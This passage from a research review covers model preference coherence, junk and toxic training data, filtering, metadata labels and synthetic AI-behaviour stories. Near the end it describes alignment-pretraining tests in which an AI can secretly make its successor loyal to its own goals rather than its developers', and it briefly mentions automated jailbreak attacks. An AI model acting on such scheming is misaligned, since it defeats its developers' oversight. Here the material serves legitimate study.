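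The low number of sets that fit a mixture also needs careful interpretation, because a model can fail the mixture test while following one ranking almost perfectly. For example, if a model picks A over B and B over C with a probability of 99%, and A over C with a probability of 95%, it fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. In practice, at least three of the eight decisive sets fitted no mixture. Wasson and colleagues do not report how far each set was from the nearest mixture or what numerical tolerance the test used, so some of the 47 failures may be very small.

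Some of the wrongs may also represent their intended principles better than others. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so a model that puts physical care first may be responding to severity. This affects what the rankings mean but not whether the choices are transitive.

### Rankings that appear only in the average

Researchers often pool a model's answers across questions and wordings before looking for a ranking. To test the effect of this, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices. For four of the five models, the averaged choices fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and the four models' rankings were nearly identical. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models share a stable, humanlike set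 of moral priorities.

Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not appear in any single set. The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but its detailed results contradict this, because GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both presentation orders of the fourth block.

Pooling sets of choices that fail the mixture test can easily produce a set that passes. The reverse cannot happen, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Suppose that in one presentation order a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, and in the other order it makes the opposite choices 90% of the time. Both sets fail badly, but their averages are all 50%, which passes every test.

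The tidy moral ranking is therefore an average that the researchers calculated, not one that the model formed. Pooling choices can cancel a bias towards the first option or estimate what a model chooses overall, but it cannot show that the model applies the pooled ranking on any particular occasion. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted call for the same caution, because they combined choices from all four wordings and both orders. If a model followed a different ranking for each order, their method would find two rankings.

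### Base models and gambles

None of the moral experiments above included a base model. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) did, but it used gambles. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, half of them base models. A typical question offered a choice between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The models made 60,000 choices in all, across five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the amounts and chances.

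For every model, set and format, the researchers compared weak transitivity and the mixture model with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a violation only if the data favored the unrestricted model by more than about three to one. Out of 600 comparisons, they found 11 violations, ten of the mixture model and one of weak transitivity. All 11 were in chat or instruct models, including seven in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture model consistently described the base models best.

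A larger follow-up suggests a more mundane explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like good evidence that pretraining leaves a mixture and post-training disturbs it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 models and read their first-token probabilities. Base models passed the mixture test in 28.5 of 30 conditions on average, compared with 24.9 for instruction-tuned models. But they did worse on weak transitivity, with 19.9 passes against 24.4, and no base model met a stricter standard that requires probabilities of at least 75%.

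Weak preferences would explain this pattern, because probabilities close to 50% always fit a mixture. The effect of temperature supports this explanation. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, which pulls all probabilities towards 50%, the average number of mixture passes rose from 25.2 to 28.1. They do not consider this a gain in coherence. The gambles also give little reason for a strong preference, since the two in the example are worth $1.46 and $1.58 on average. The base models may have had several rankings of the gambles or hardly any preference between them.

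The cycles in these experiments also followed a pattern. In each set of gambles, the chance of winning rises in small steps from A to C while the prize falls. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people ignore small differences in the chance and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Someone who follows this rule prefers A to B and B to C because of the larger prize, but C to A because of the better chance. Of the 330 cycles that Song and colleagues found, 222 had this form. Researchers still dispute whether people choose this way. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals.

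If a model does follow such a rule, it applies one consistent procedure that cannot be turned into a ranking, so it has neither one ranking nor several. A moral rule of this kind would be to choose the experiment with less animal suffering when the difference in suffering is large, and the one with the greater medical benefit when the difference is small. A writer could apply that rule sincerely and consistently and still make choices that form a cycle.

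### Why the studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues say that no random utility model can explain their data, and recommend a mixture. Wasson and colleagues call a mixture a "general random utility model", and usually reject it. The two groups disagree partly because they use the term differently. All random utility models describe a choice as a comparison of scores that vary by chance, but they differ in how the scores can vary.

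Chawla and colleagues assume that each option's score varies independently and by the same amount. Wasson and colleagues allow the scores to vary together in any way. For example, if the same persona likes both A and C, their scores can rise together whenever that persona answers. This general version covers every possible mixture of rankings.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use the term in a third sense. They treat the model's raw scores for the possible answer tokens as utilities, and the randomness of sampling as noise. Any language model that samples its answers fits this description on a single question, whatever it prefers, so fitting it does not show that the model's answers to different questions are coherent. The researchers test that coherence separately.

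The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted is a special case of the general model that Wasson and colleagues test. Each of its components is a ranking with independent noise, which is equivalent to a random draw from many rankings, as is a coin toss. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also lists mixtures of this type as examples of random utility. If a set of choices fails the general test, no mixture of this kind can match it exactly, however many rankings it contains. But Chawla and colleagues showed only that several rankings predict better than one. A mixture can do that without matching the choices exactly, so both findings may be correct.

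The studies also differ in what they measured and how much error they allowed.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues | Song and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the choice | Repeated answers, some after reasoning | First-token probabilities, no reasoning | Repeated one-token answers |
| Items in each set | 50 people, jokes, cities or isotopes | 7 moral violations | 5 gambles |
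| Pooled for the mixture test | Wordings and orders | Nothing | Orders |
| What counts in favor of a mixture | Better predictions than one ranking | An exact fit | A better fit than unrestricted choices |

First-token probabilities have no sampling error, but they measure the model's answer before it has reasoned, and reasoning can change the answer. Repeated sampling can include the reasoning, but the model may then start from different considerations in each sample, which could look like several rankings.

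This difference alone does not explain the conflict, because mixtures of rankings can also fail to fit sampled answers. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from 8,807 sets drawn from 18 Apple Watches. They asked about each set 2,000 times, with the watches in random order. Neither model's choices fitted any mixture of rankings, although DeepSeek's came closer. With that many answers, researchers can detect even a small departure from a mixture. Many of the sets also had more than two watches, which gives a mixture more ways to fail because a third option can change how a model compares the other two.

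Buchanan and Foster observed that effect with investments. Their twelve models made almost perfectly transitive choices between pairs of investments, but adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Each investment had only an expected return and a level of risk. Such items are probably easier to rank transitively than items like stray cats and disloyal ambassadors, so the choice of items may explain much of the difference between studies.

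### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle part of the disagreement without new experiments. Wasson and colleagues have published their probabilities, so others could fit one ranking with equal noise, one ranking with unequal noise, and mixtures of two or three rankings to the same 60 sets, then report how far each fit is from the data instead of a pass or a failure. They could also use simple arithmetic to check the choices that Chawla and colleagues collected against the triangle inequalities, separately for each wording and order.

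Researchers cannot use win rates for separate pairs to distinguish a model whose personas have opposite rankings from one with no preferences. They need several answers from the same persona to tell the two apart.

Researchers could have a base model write the opening of a page, perhaps a paragraph about the author's work. They would then add each comparison separately to that same opening, so that no answer follows another. They would repeat this with hundreds of openings, varying the order, wording and labels after each one, and then run the same test on the post-trained model.

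If a model is a mixture of the three personas from the drug-trial example and draws one separately for each question, its three answers will form a cycle a third of the time. If the opening makes clear which persona is writing, its answers should never form a cycle. A model that chooses each answer by coin toss would produce cycles a quarter of the time, whether or not the opening identifies the persona. A model with one set of values would give the same ranking after nearly every opening. If a model prefers certain answer positions or letters, its rankings would flip when those change.

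Asking each question separately matters because earlier answers can change later ones. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices between gambles, the average number of weak-transitivity passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and mixture passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7. These drops don't rule out the idea that a model infers a persona from its own answers and stays in character, because each comparison followed a different history, and different histories could have brought out different personas. The combined answers would then not come from one mixture.

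Researchers would also need factual questions of similar difficulty, such as ones about city populations, to estimate how many rankings confusion alone produces. To connect the results with pretraining, they could train a small base model from scratch on pages by invented authors who hold a few known moral rankings. If the model had learned a mixture, the openings would lead to those rankings in roughly the proportions of the training text. If it had averaged the authors' values, most openings would lead to a compromise ranking that no author held.

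## What low-quality and toxic text does, and what removing it changes

Several experiments have varied the amount of low-quality or toxic text in a model's training data to see how the model changes. The two kinds of text have quite different effects.

### Junk and the capacity to store knowledge

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how far junk text reduces the amount of knowledge a model can store. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of many sizes on synthetic biographies and estimated how many bits of biographical knowledge each stored per parameter. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter with enough training, and at least 1 bit when each biography appeared only 100 times.

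The researchers then took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people. In a run with 200,000 useful biographies, each junk biography appeared 0.2 times on average, so the model could learn almost nothing from it. The model still saw every useful biography 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than a model trained with 100 exposures and no junk. After 300 exposures, it stored a third as much as the model without junk, and after 1,000 exposures, about three-quarters as much.

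The researchers made the training run eight times longer, so junk did not displace good text in this experiment. The model probably wasted much of its learning on details that never came up again. But when the junk seven-eighths of the training text repeated the same 1,000 biographies, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. A slogan that spammers repeat a million times may therefore do less damage than a million different product serial numbers.

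The researchers reversed most of the damage by putting one special token at the start of every useful biography, without giving the model any other sign of what the token meant. The loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the model matched the result for 100 exposures without junk. They suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page could have the same effect. This fits the earlier experiments with tagged statements, in which a model absorbed more from statements whose tag had proved reliable.

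The junk biographies were not abusive or badly written, so the experiment isolates the harm done by useless text. This suggests that useless text probably interferes most with learning values that few pages express. Thousands of authors defend animal testing on medical grounds, so a model will see their reasoning many times. It may see a small religious community's rules about the treatment of animals only a few times among millions of pages of trivia. If it fails to store those rules, it will have to guess the community's views from those of better-documented groups.

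### Further training on junk posts

Junk text might also change how a model behaves. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this on four assistants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each one on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts, then briefly instruction-tuned it.

They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, based on engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second, based on content, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and high-quality posts. Its labels matched those of human readers 76% of the time.

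Short, popular posts did the most harm. After training on them, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57% of a set of school science questions when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 72% after training on long, unpopular posts. In most of its wrong answers, it skipped the reasoning altogether. Training on posts chosen only for being short also lowered the score, but by less.

The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test about what to do in everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose sharply, but no other model's did.

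| Model | Psychopathy score without the posts | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

About half of Llama's increase also occurred with the comparison posts, so that half was not specific to junk. In Qwen 3 4B, the score fell sharply with both kinds of post.

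It is unclear whether Llama's scores reflect a change in values. Two of the four options in each TRAIT question express the trait, so random answers would score about 50. After training on the junk rather than the comparison posts, Llama scored 47 instead of 22 on narcissism and 64 instead of 75 on agreeableness. Both scores were closer to 50, as they would be if the model had become worse at understanding the questions. But random answers would not produce a psychopathy score of 76, and the model's conscientiousness score stayed near 90.

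A change of persona is also a doubtful explanation. The short, popular posts contained more anger and more uses of "I" than the comparison posts, which could suggest a self-absorbed author. But the posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk had the same features, and they raised both Llama's agreeableness, from 71 to 82, and its psychopathy, from 26 to 46. Few authors are both unusually agreeable and unusually psychopathic. Psychopathy also did not rise steadily with the share of this kind of junk. It was 9 when junk made up 80% of the posts, lower than with no junk.

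Almost any further training seems to erode the model's earlier safety training, which is a more ordinary explanation for the safety results. On a test of harmful requests, where a higher score means more harmful replies, Llama scored 61 without any of the posts and 89 after training on the junk posts. But it also scored 75 after further training on C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages, and 83 after a random sample of tweets. The length of the posts mattered more than their popularity. The score was 29 points higher after short posts than after long ones, but only 6 points higher after popular posts than after unpopular ones.

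Ten times as much instruction tuning repaired only part of the damage, leaving Llama about 17 points worse than the original on both the science questions and the harmful requests. A learning rate ten times smaller, which makes each training step change the model less, prevented most of the loss of reasoning ability in the first place.

No outside group appears to have published a replication. Xing and colleagues also do not claim to have simulated pretraining from scratch, where junk is a small part of a large, varied dataset. Their experiment shows that training a finished assistant on a small set of short posts can damage its reasoning. Their evidence that such posts instill bad values comes mostly from one model.

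### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of two large public text collections. They identified toxic documents with Perspective API, a tool that scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. They then tested how often each model wrote toxic text, and how well it recognised such text after fine-tuning on examples.

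Removing toxic documents made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The models best at recognising it were trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores removed. The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of C4, also lowered performance on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. That loss may be partly due to having less training text.

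Filtering for quality had almost the opposite effect. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that scores documents by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing low-scoring documents made models better at answering questions and recognising toxic text, but the models also wrote more toxic text.

Books partly explain the pattern, because they scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Leaving out books, about 7% of one collection, cut the models' toxic writing by 6% and slightly lowered their ability to recognize toxic text. Leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the collection, increased toxic writing by 4%. But removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic, so a single quality score cannot explain the pattern.

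Removing badly written text may therefore increase the share of well-written text about cruelty in the training data, such as a novel in which a torturer defends what he does for several pages.

### Why a model may need bad examples

A model that recognises abusive text might be easier to train not to produce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training versions of OLMo 1B on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice from different random starting points.

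Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network often represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, like the persona vectors described earlier. It usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

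Overlap makes a concept hard to suppress without side effects. Suppose the directions for insults and for frank medical language have an overlap of 0.8. Moving the network's activity 5 units away from insults also moves it 4 units away from frank medical language, so the model may become more polite but no longer be useful to a doctor. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 1 unit.

Separating the two does little to improve predictions if insults are rare. A dedicated direction for insults helps only when insults appear, and the network can use the space for something more common. Li and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one source of patterns was rare in the training data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added data from that source, their entanglement fell towards the average for the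 others.

A simple classifier was trained on the output of each attention head in OLMo models to tell toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone, but that model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which are the useful ones for steering.

To steer a model, the researchers took 30 such heads and pushed their activity away from toxicity while the model generated text. They gave each model openings to continue from ToxiGen, which covers statements about 13 demographic groups, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general language ability.

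| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
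| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. When both were steered with the same strength, it was less toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. But strong steering also damaged its language more, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering had lower toxicity and lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering. With medium steering, the 4chan model had nearly the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering, and it was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

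Ordinary post-training showed a similar pattern. After preference optimisation with DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the model trained on C4 alone and 27.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. 4chan text helped most when it made up about 10% to 15% of the training data, and larger shares made toxicity harder to remove.

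The researchers also used an automated attack that searches for prompts to elicit harmful replies. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment's main weakness is that models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total. Training further models with the same amount of extra text from a polite forum would show how much of the benefit comes from abusive text and how much from larger and more varied training data. The models were also small, and a scoring tool that responds largely to rude language may miss politely expressed contempt.

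Still, the results suggest why toxic text need not give an assistant toxic values. A model that has learned abuse as a distinct style of writing can predict abusive authors without treating their style as normal, and post-training can then suppress that style specifically. The same might hold for moral doctrines, though these experiments did not test it. A model trained on many defences of cruelty may be better at recognising one, and easier to train away from it, than a model trained only on fragments.

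*RealToxicityPrompts* found that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit it. This is what one would expect if the training made the abusive personas less likely but did not remove them.

Developers can also mark bad text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that inserts a special warning token into passages that a safety check flags as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contains the token. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure steers away from continuations that make the token likely. The model still learns to predict unsafe text, but learning to predict the token as well encourages it to represent that text separately.

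### Removing a capability, a tone or a value

Filters can have at least three effects on a model, and testing for one may not reveal the others. One effect is to remove a capability, which is the aim when a developer filters out every page about making a virus more infectious. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining text unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Such a filter need not change whether the model condemns biological weapons, because text condemning them rarely includes instructions and so mostly stays in the data.

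Toxicity filters mostly target tone. They would remove a post that calls laboratory workers scum but keep a polite essay arguing that animals have no moral claims. A model trained on the remaining text may write more politely while defending the same positions. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, filtering changed the models' tone and made them worse at recognising abuse, but the tests did not measure the models' values.

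To show that filtering changed a model's values, researchers have to measure the model's choices. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for text about AI. A base model trained without most of that text chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for one trained on the unfiltered data. The filter removed text by subject, so it took out harmless discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines.

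Fine-tuning data takes less work to filter than pretraining data, but it can be hard to tell what to remove. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could read a fine-tuning dataset and predict which kinds of misconduct it would cause. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misconduct, including sycophancy and deception. When asked directly, leading models predicted the results about as well as chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%, on a test where half the answers were yes.

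A more structured method was right 69.7% of the time. An AI auditor searched the dataset and reported its harmful patterns, and a second step rated how coherently these pushed towards each fault. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. The dataset's strongest push towards any fault was by far the most useful signal, whichever fault the question was about. This fits the view that narrow examples teach a model about a broad type of character.

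Chen and colleagues then used these signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a widely used collection of conversations. In most cases, the models trained on the remaining examples gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor they behaved hardly any better than models trained on the full collection. Google DeepMind similarly found that removing examples of unwanted behaviour often has surprisingly little effect.

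### Whose norms a filter keeps

Filters can also unintentionally shift the balance between moral views. Suppose that of every 100 pages on animal testing, 60 condemn it and 40 defend it, and that the condemning pages use angrier language. If a toxicity filter with no rule about animals removes half of the condemning pages and a tenth of the defending ones, 30 condemning pages and 36 defending ones remain. The condemning share falls from 60% to about 45%, and an ideal model's most likely answer would switch from "wrong" to "acceptable".

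How often this happens depends on which text the classifiers were trained to rate highly. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google trained PaLM's quality classifier on Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and Meta trained LLaMA's on pages that Wikipedia cites. Encyclopedia writers and the people they cite are not representative of the general population, so a classifier trained on their prose will tend to give higher scores to text that shares their subjects and style, and probably some of their opinions.

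The classifiers also make mistakes unrelated to morals. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, medical papers, academic articles and computer code received low quality scores, even though many of them are careful work. A strict quality filter could remove much of the writing in which scientists explain why they use animals, but keep what journalists write about them. Perspective API labels some neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect the norms of the people who rated its training examples.

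Selecting text for quality can also change its subject matter. In the brain-rot experiment, the posts that GPT-4o-mini rated high-quality included many long political commentaries, which made their average mood more negative than that of the junk posts. Training on the high-quality posts therefore exposed a model to more political argument as well as better writing.

These figures show that filters keep some kinds of writing more often than others, but they do not measure how much filtering changes a finished model's moral choices. To measure that, researchers could record the moral positions in a collection of text before and after filtering, train a model on each version, and compare the models' choices. The two versions would have to be the same size, since Longpre and colleagues' strictest filters also removed a large share of the training text.

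Some developers deliberately filter training data by viewpoint. Ball and Hackemann cite 2024 reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official newspaper has also worked on a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. The effects can spread to models whose developers didn't choose them. Ball and Hackemann also cite studies finding that Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the government's influence on the available text.

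Filtering of this kind might make a model's values look more coherent, because the model would have fewer rival outlooks. But if Li and colleagues' findings about toxicity extend to moral views, the model would also be worse at recognising the missing outlooks and harder to steer towards them later.

### Disagreement at equal quality

None of these experiments separates moral disagreement from bad writing. Posts on 4chan differ from ordinary web pages in subject, politics and tone. Popular tweets differ from unpopular ones in mood, and a toxicity filter removes more text on some subjects than on others. The junk biographies were useless but did not contradict the useful ones. Krestnikov varied contradiction and kept the style constant, but only in mathematics and simple facts.

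Researchers could separate the effects of contradiction and abuse by extending the test proposed earlier, which compares two models, one trained on authors who agree and one on authors who disagree. They would make a polite and an abusive version of each collection, with the same arguments and amount of detail. If contradiction causes incoherent choices, making the text polite should not help the model trained on disagreement. If abuse causes them, the two models trained on abusive text should choose less coherently than the two trained on polite text, even when all the authors agree.

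Researchers could also try to steer each model towards condemning or defending animal testing. Training on both sides would have rewarded a model for representing them separately, so steering should move that model further in either direction with less damage to its other abilities.

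## Adding commentary, labels and examples to the training text

Developers can label contradictory or abusive text instead of removing it, so that the model learns which kind of text it is predicting. They can also add text of their own, such as comments on existing pages or stories about how an AI behaves.

### Labels that mark text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the training text for toxicity, and a program then puts a marker before each sentence that labels it as acceptable or toxic. The model trains on all of this text in the usual way, so it learns to predict both kinds of sentence and to associate each kind with its marker. To get acceptable text, a user's program puts the "acceptable" marker at the start of the model's input.

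The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Text from a standard model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, and text from the model trained with markers scored 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The same classifier scored the training text and the output, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier detects.

Removing toxic documents also worked well, but unlike conditional training, it made the model worse at a reading test. Using the markers from the start also helped. In a parallel experiment on leaks of personal information, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models that saw markers only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively.

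Korbak and colleagues then had another model write prompts to provoke abuse and improve them over ten rounds. The model trained with markers stayed far less toxic than the standard one, but its replies got worse with each round, with no sign of levelling off. The abusive personas were probably still in the model, as with the selected text in *RealToxicityPrompts*.

### Labels that name the source

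A marker for politeness does not distinguish between two groups that are both polite. Suppose again that 60% of authors rate animal testing at 1 and 40% rate it at 9, and that both groups write courteously. The "good" marker then appears before both ratings, so the smallest possible loss is still 0.97 bits.

The name of the website is more useful, because it changes the weight that an ideal model gives to each source. Suppose 61% of the ratings come from campaign sites, where 95% of writers give a 1, and 39% come from laboratory sites, where 95% give a 9. With the site's name at the top of the page, the smallest possible loss falls to 0.29 bits, because the kind of site predicts most of the disagreement. Without the name, an ideal model still assigns a probability of 60% to a 1 and 40% to a 9, so the label has not changed the overall mixture. The name also helps much less on a forum where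 both groups post.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. A model that saw domains throughout training averaged 50.3 on tests without them, compared with 55.7 for a standard model.

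The method worked equally well when the researchers replaced each domain with a random string. Apparently the labels only have to show which pages come from the same site, so a model could learn what a site's writers have in common without a label identifying them as campaigners.

Labels also give users some control over the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put the web address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% with 4chan's address and 54.7% with no address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. They trained each version only once and did not test values or conflicting claims.

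*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to the problem of contradiction, because it tested questions whose right answer depends on the place. Models pretrained on news articles labeled with their origin were modestly but consistently better at choosing the right answer than models given this information only in the prompt. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, which often reveals both the country and the news outlet. The same test would work for dates, since the right answer to "Who is the president?" changes over time. On a moral question, a label can show who holds each view, but it cannot make one of them the right answer for a given place or year.

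Labels may also make a model worse at working out who is writing when there is no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on text generated from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. If this holds for ordinary language, a model trained with web addresses as labels might infer less about a user from a single revealing word in their question, such as "vivisection".

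*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers placed labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

### Stories about how an AI behaves

Besides labeling existing text, developers can write new text to make one type of character more common. Tice and colleagues did this in the experiment where they also filtered out text about AI.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to flag text that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as evil. They replaced the flagged text, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of other pages. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total.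 These were mock news articles, research papers, film plots and similar texts in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant. The table shows the share of bad choices before any post-training.

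| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |

Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

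The article questions are a very easy test of the method, because the researchers generated the synthetic documents from them. For each question, there were about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice in a similar situation, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The textbook questions are a fairer test because no documents were based on them, and good behaviour carried over to them almost completely. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from writing about AI safety, and both have the same two-option format. The result therefore shows that the model generalised to new situations of a familiar type, but not whether its opinions on anything else changed.

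The share of bad examples alone cannot explain the results. Suppose the web contains 1,000 passages in which an AI faces a choice of this type, and it chooses badly in 450 of them. Adding 4,000 passages with good choices would lower the bad share to 450 out of 5,000, or 9%, which matches the observed figure. Adding 4,000 passages with bad choices instead would raise it to 89%, but the observed figure was only 51%.

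One possible reason is that the model treated the misbehaving AIs as characters other than the assistant named in the prompt. Another is that the figures near 50% mostly reflect indecision. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. If so, the good stories gave the model a clear expectation that an assistant behaves well, but the bad stories did not lead it to expect the opposite.

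All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose badly on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that its early exposure to misconduct made misconduct easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with posts from 4chan.

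The stories also worked when added late. Adding them throughout training gave a rate of 13.2% after post-training, and adding about a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end gave 15.2%. The stories lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrow bad examples.

### One persona that comments on the text

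The stories that Tice and colleagues added describe AI systems from the outside. Minder and colleagues instead made the assistant a recurring author in the training text, a method they call synthetic persona pretraining.

In one study, researchers wrote a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, harm and honesty, and gave it to a language model. The model then wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the training documents. Half of those documents had been flagged as harmful and half had not. On an abusive page, for instance, the model explained what was wrong and cited the relevant article. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each was placed at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later opens the assistant's turn in conversations.

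The original documents stay in the training text, so the model still learns to predict the abuse in them. The researchers hid each reflection from the model when it predicted the rest of the page, so its predictions of the original author's words never depend on the reflection.

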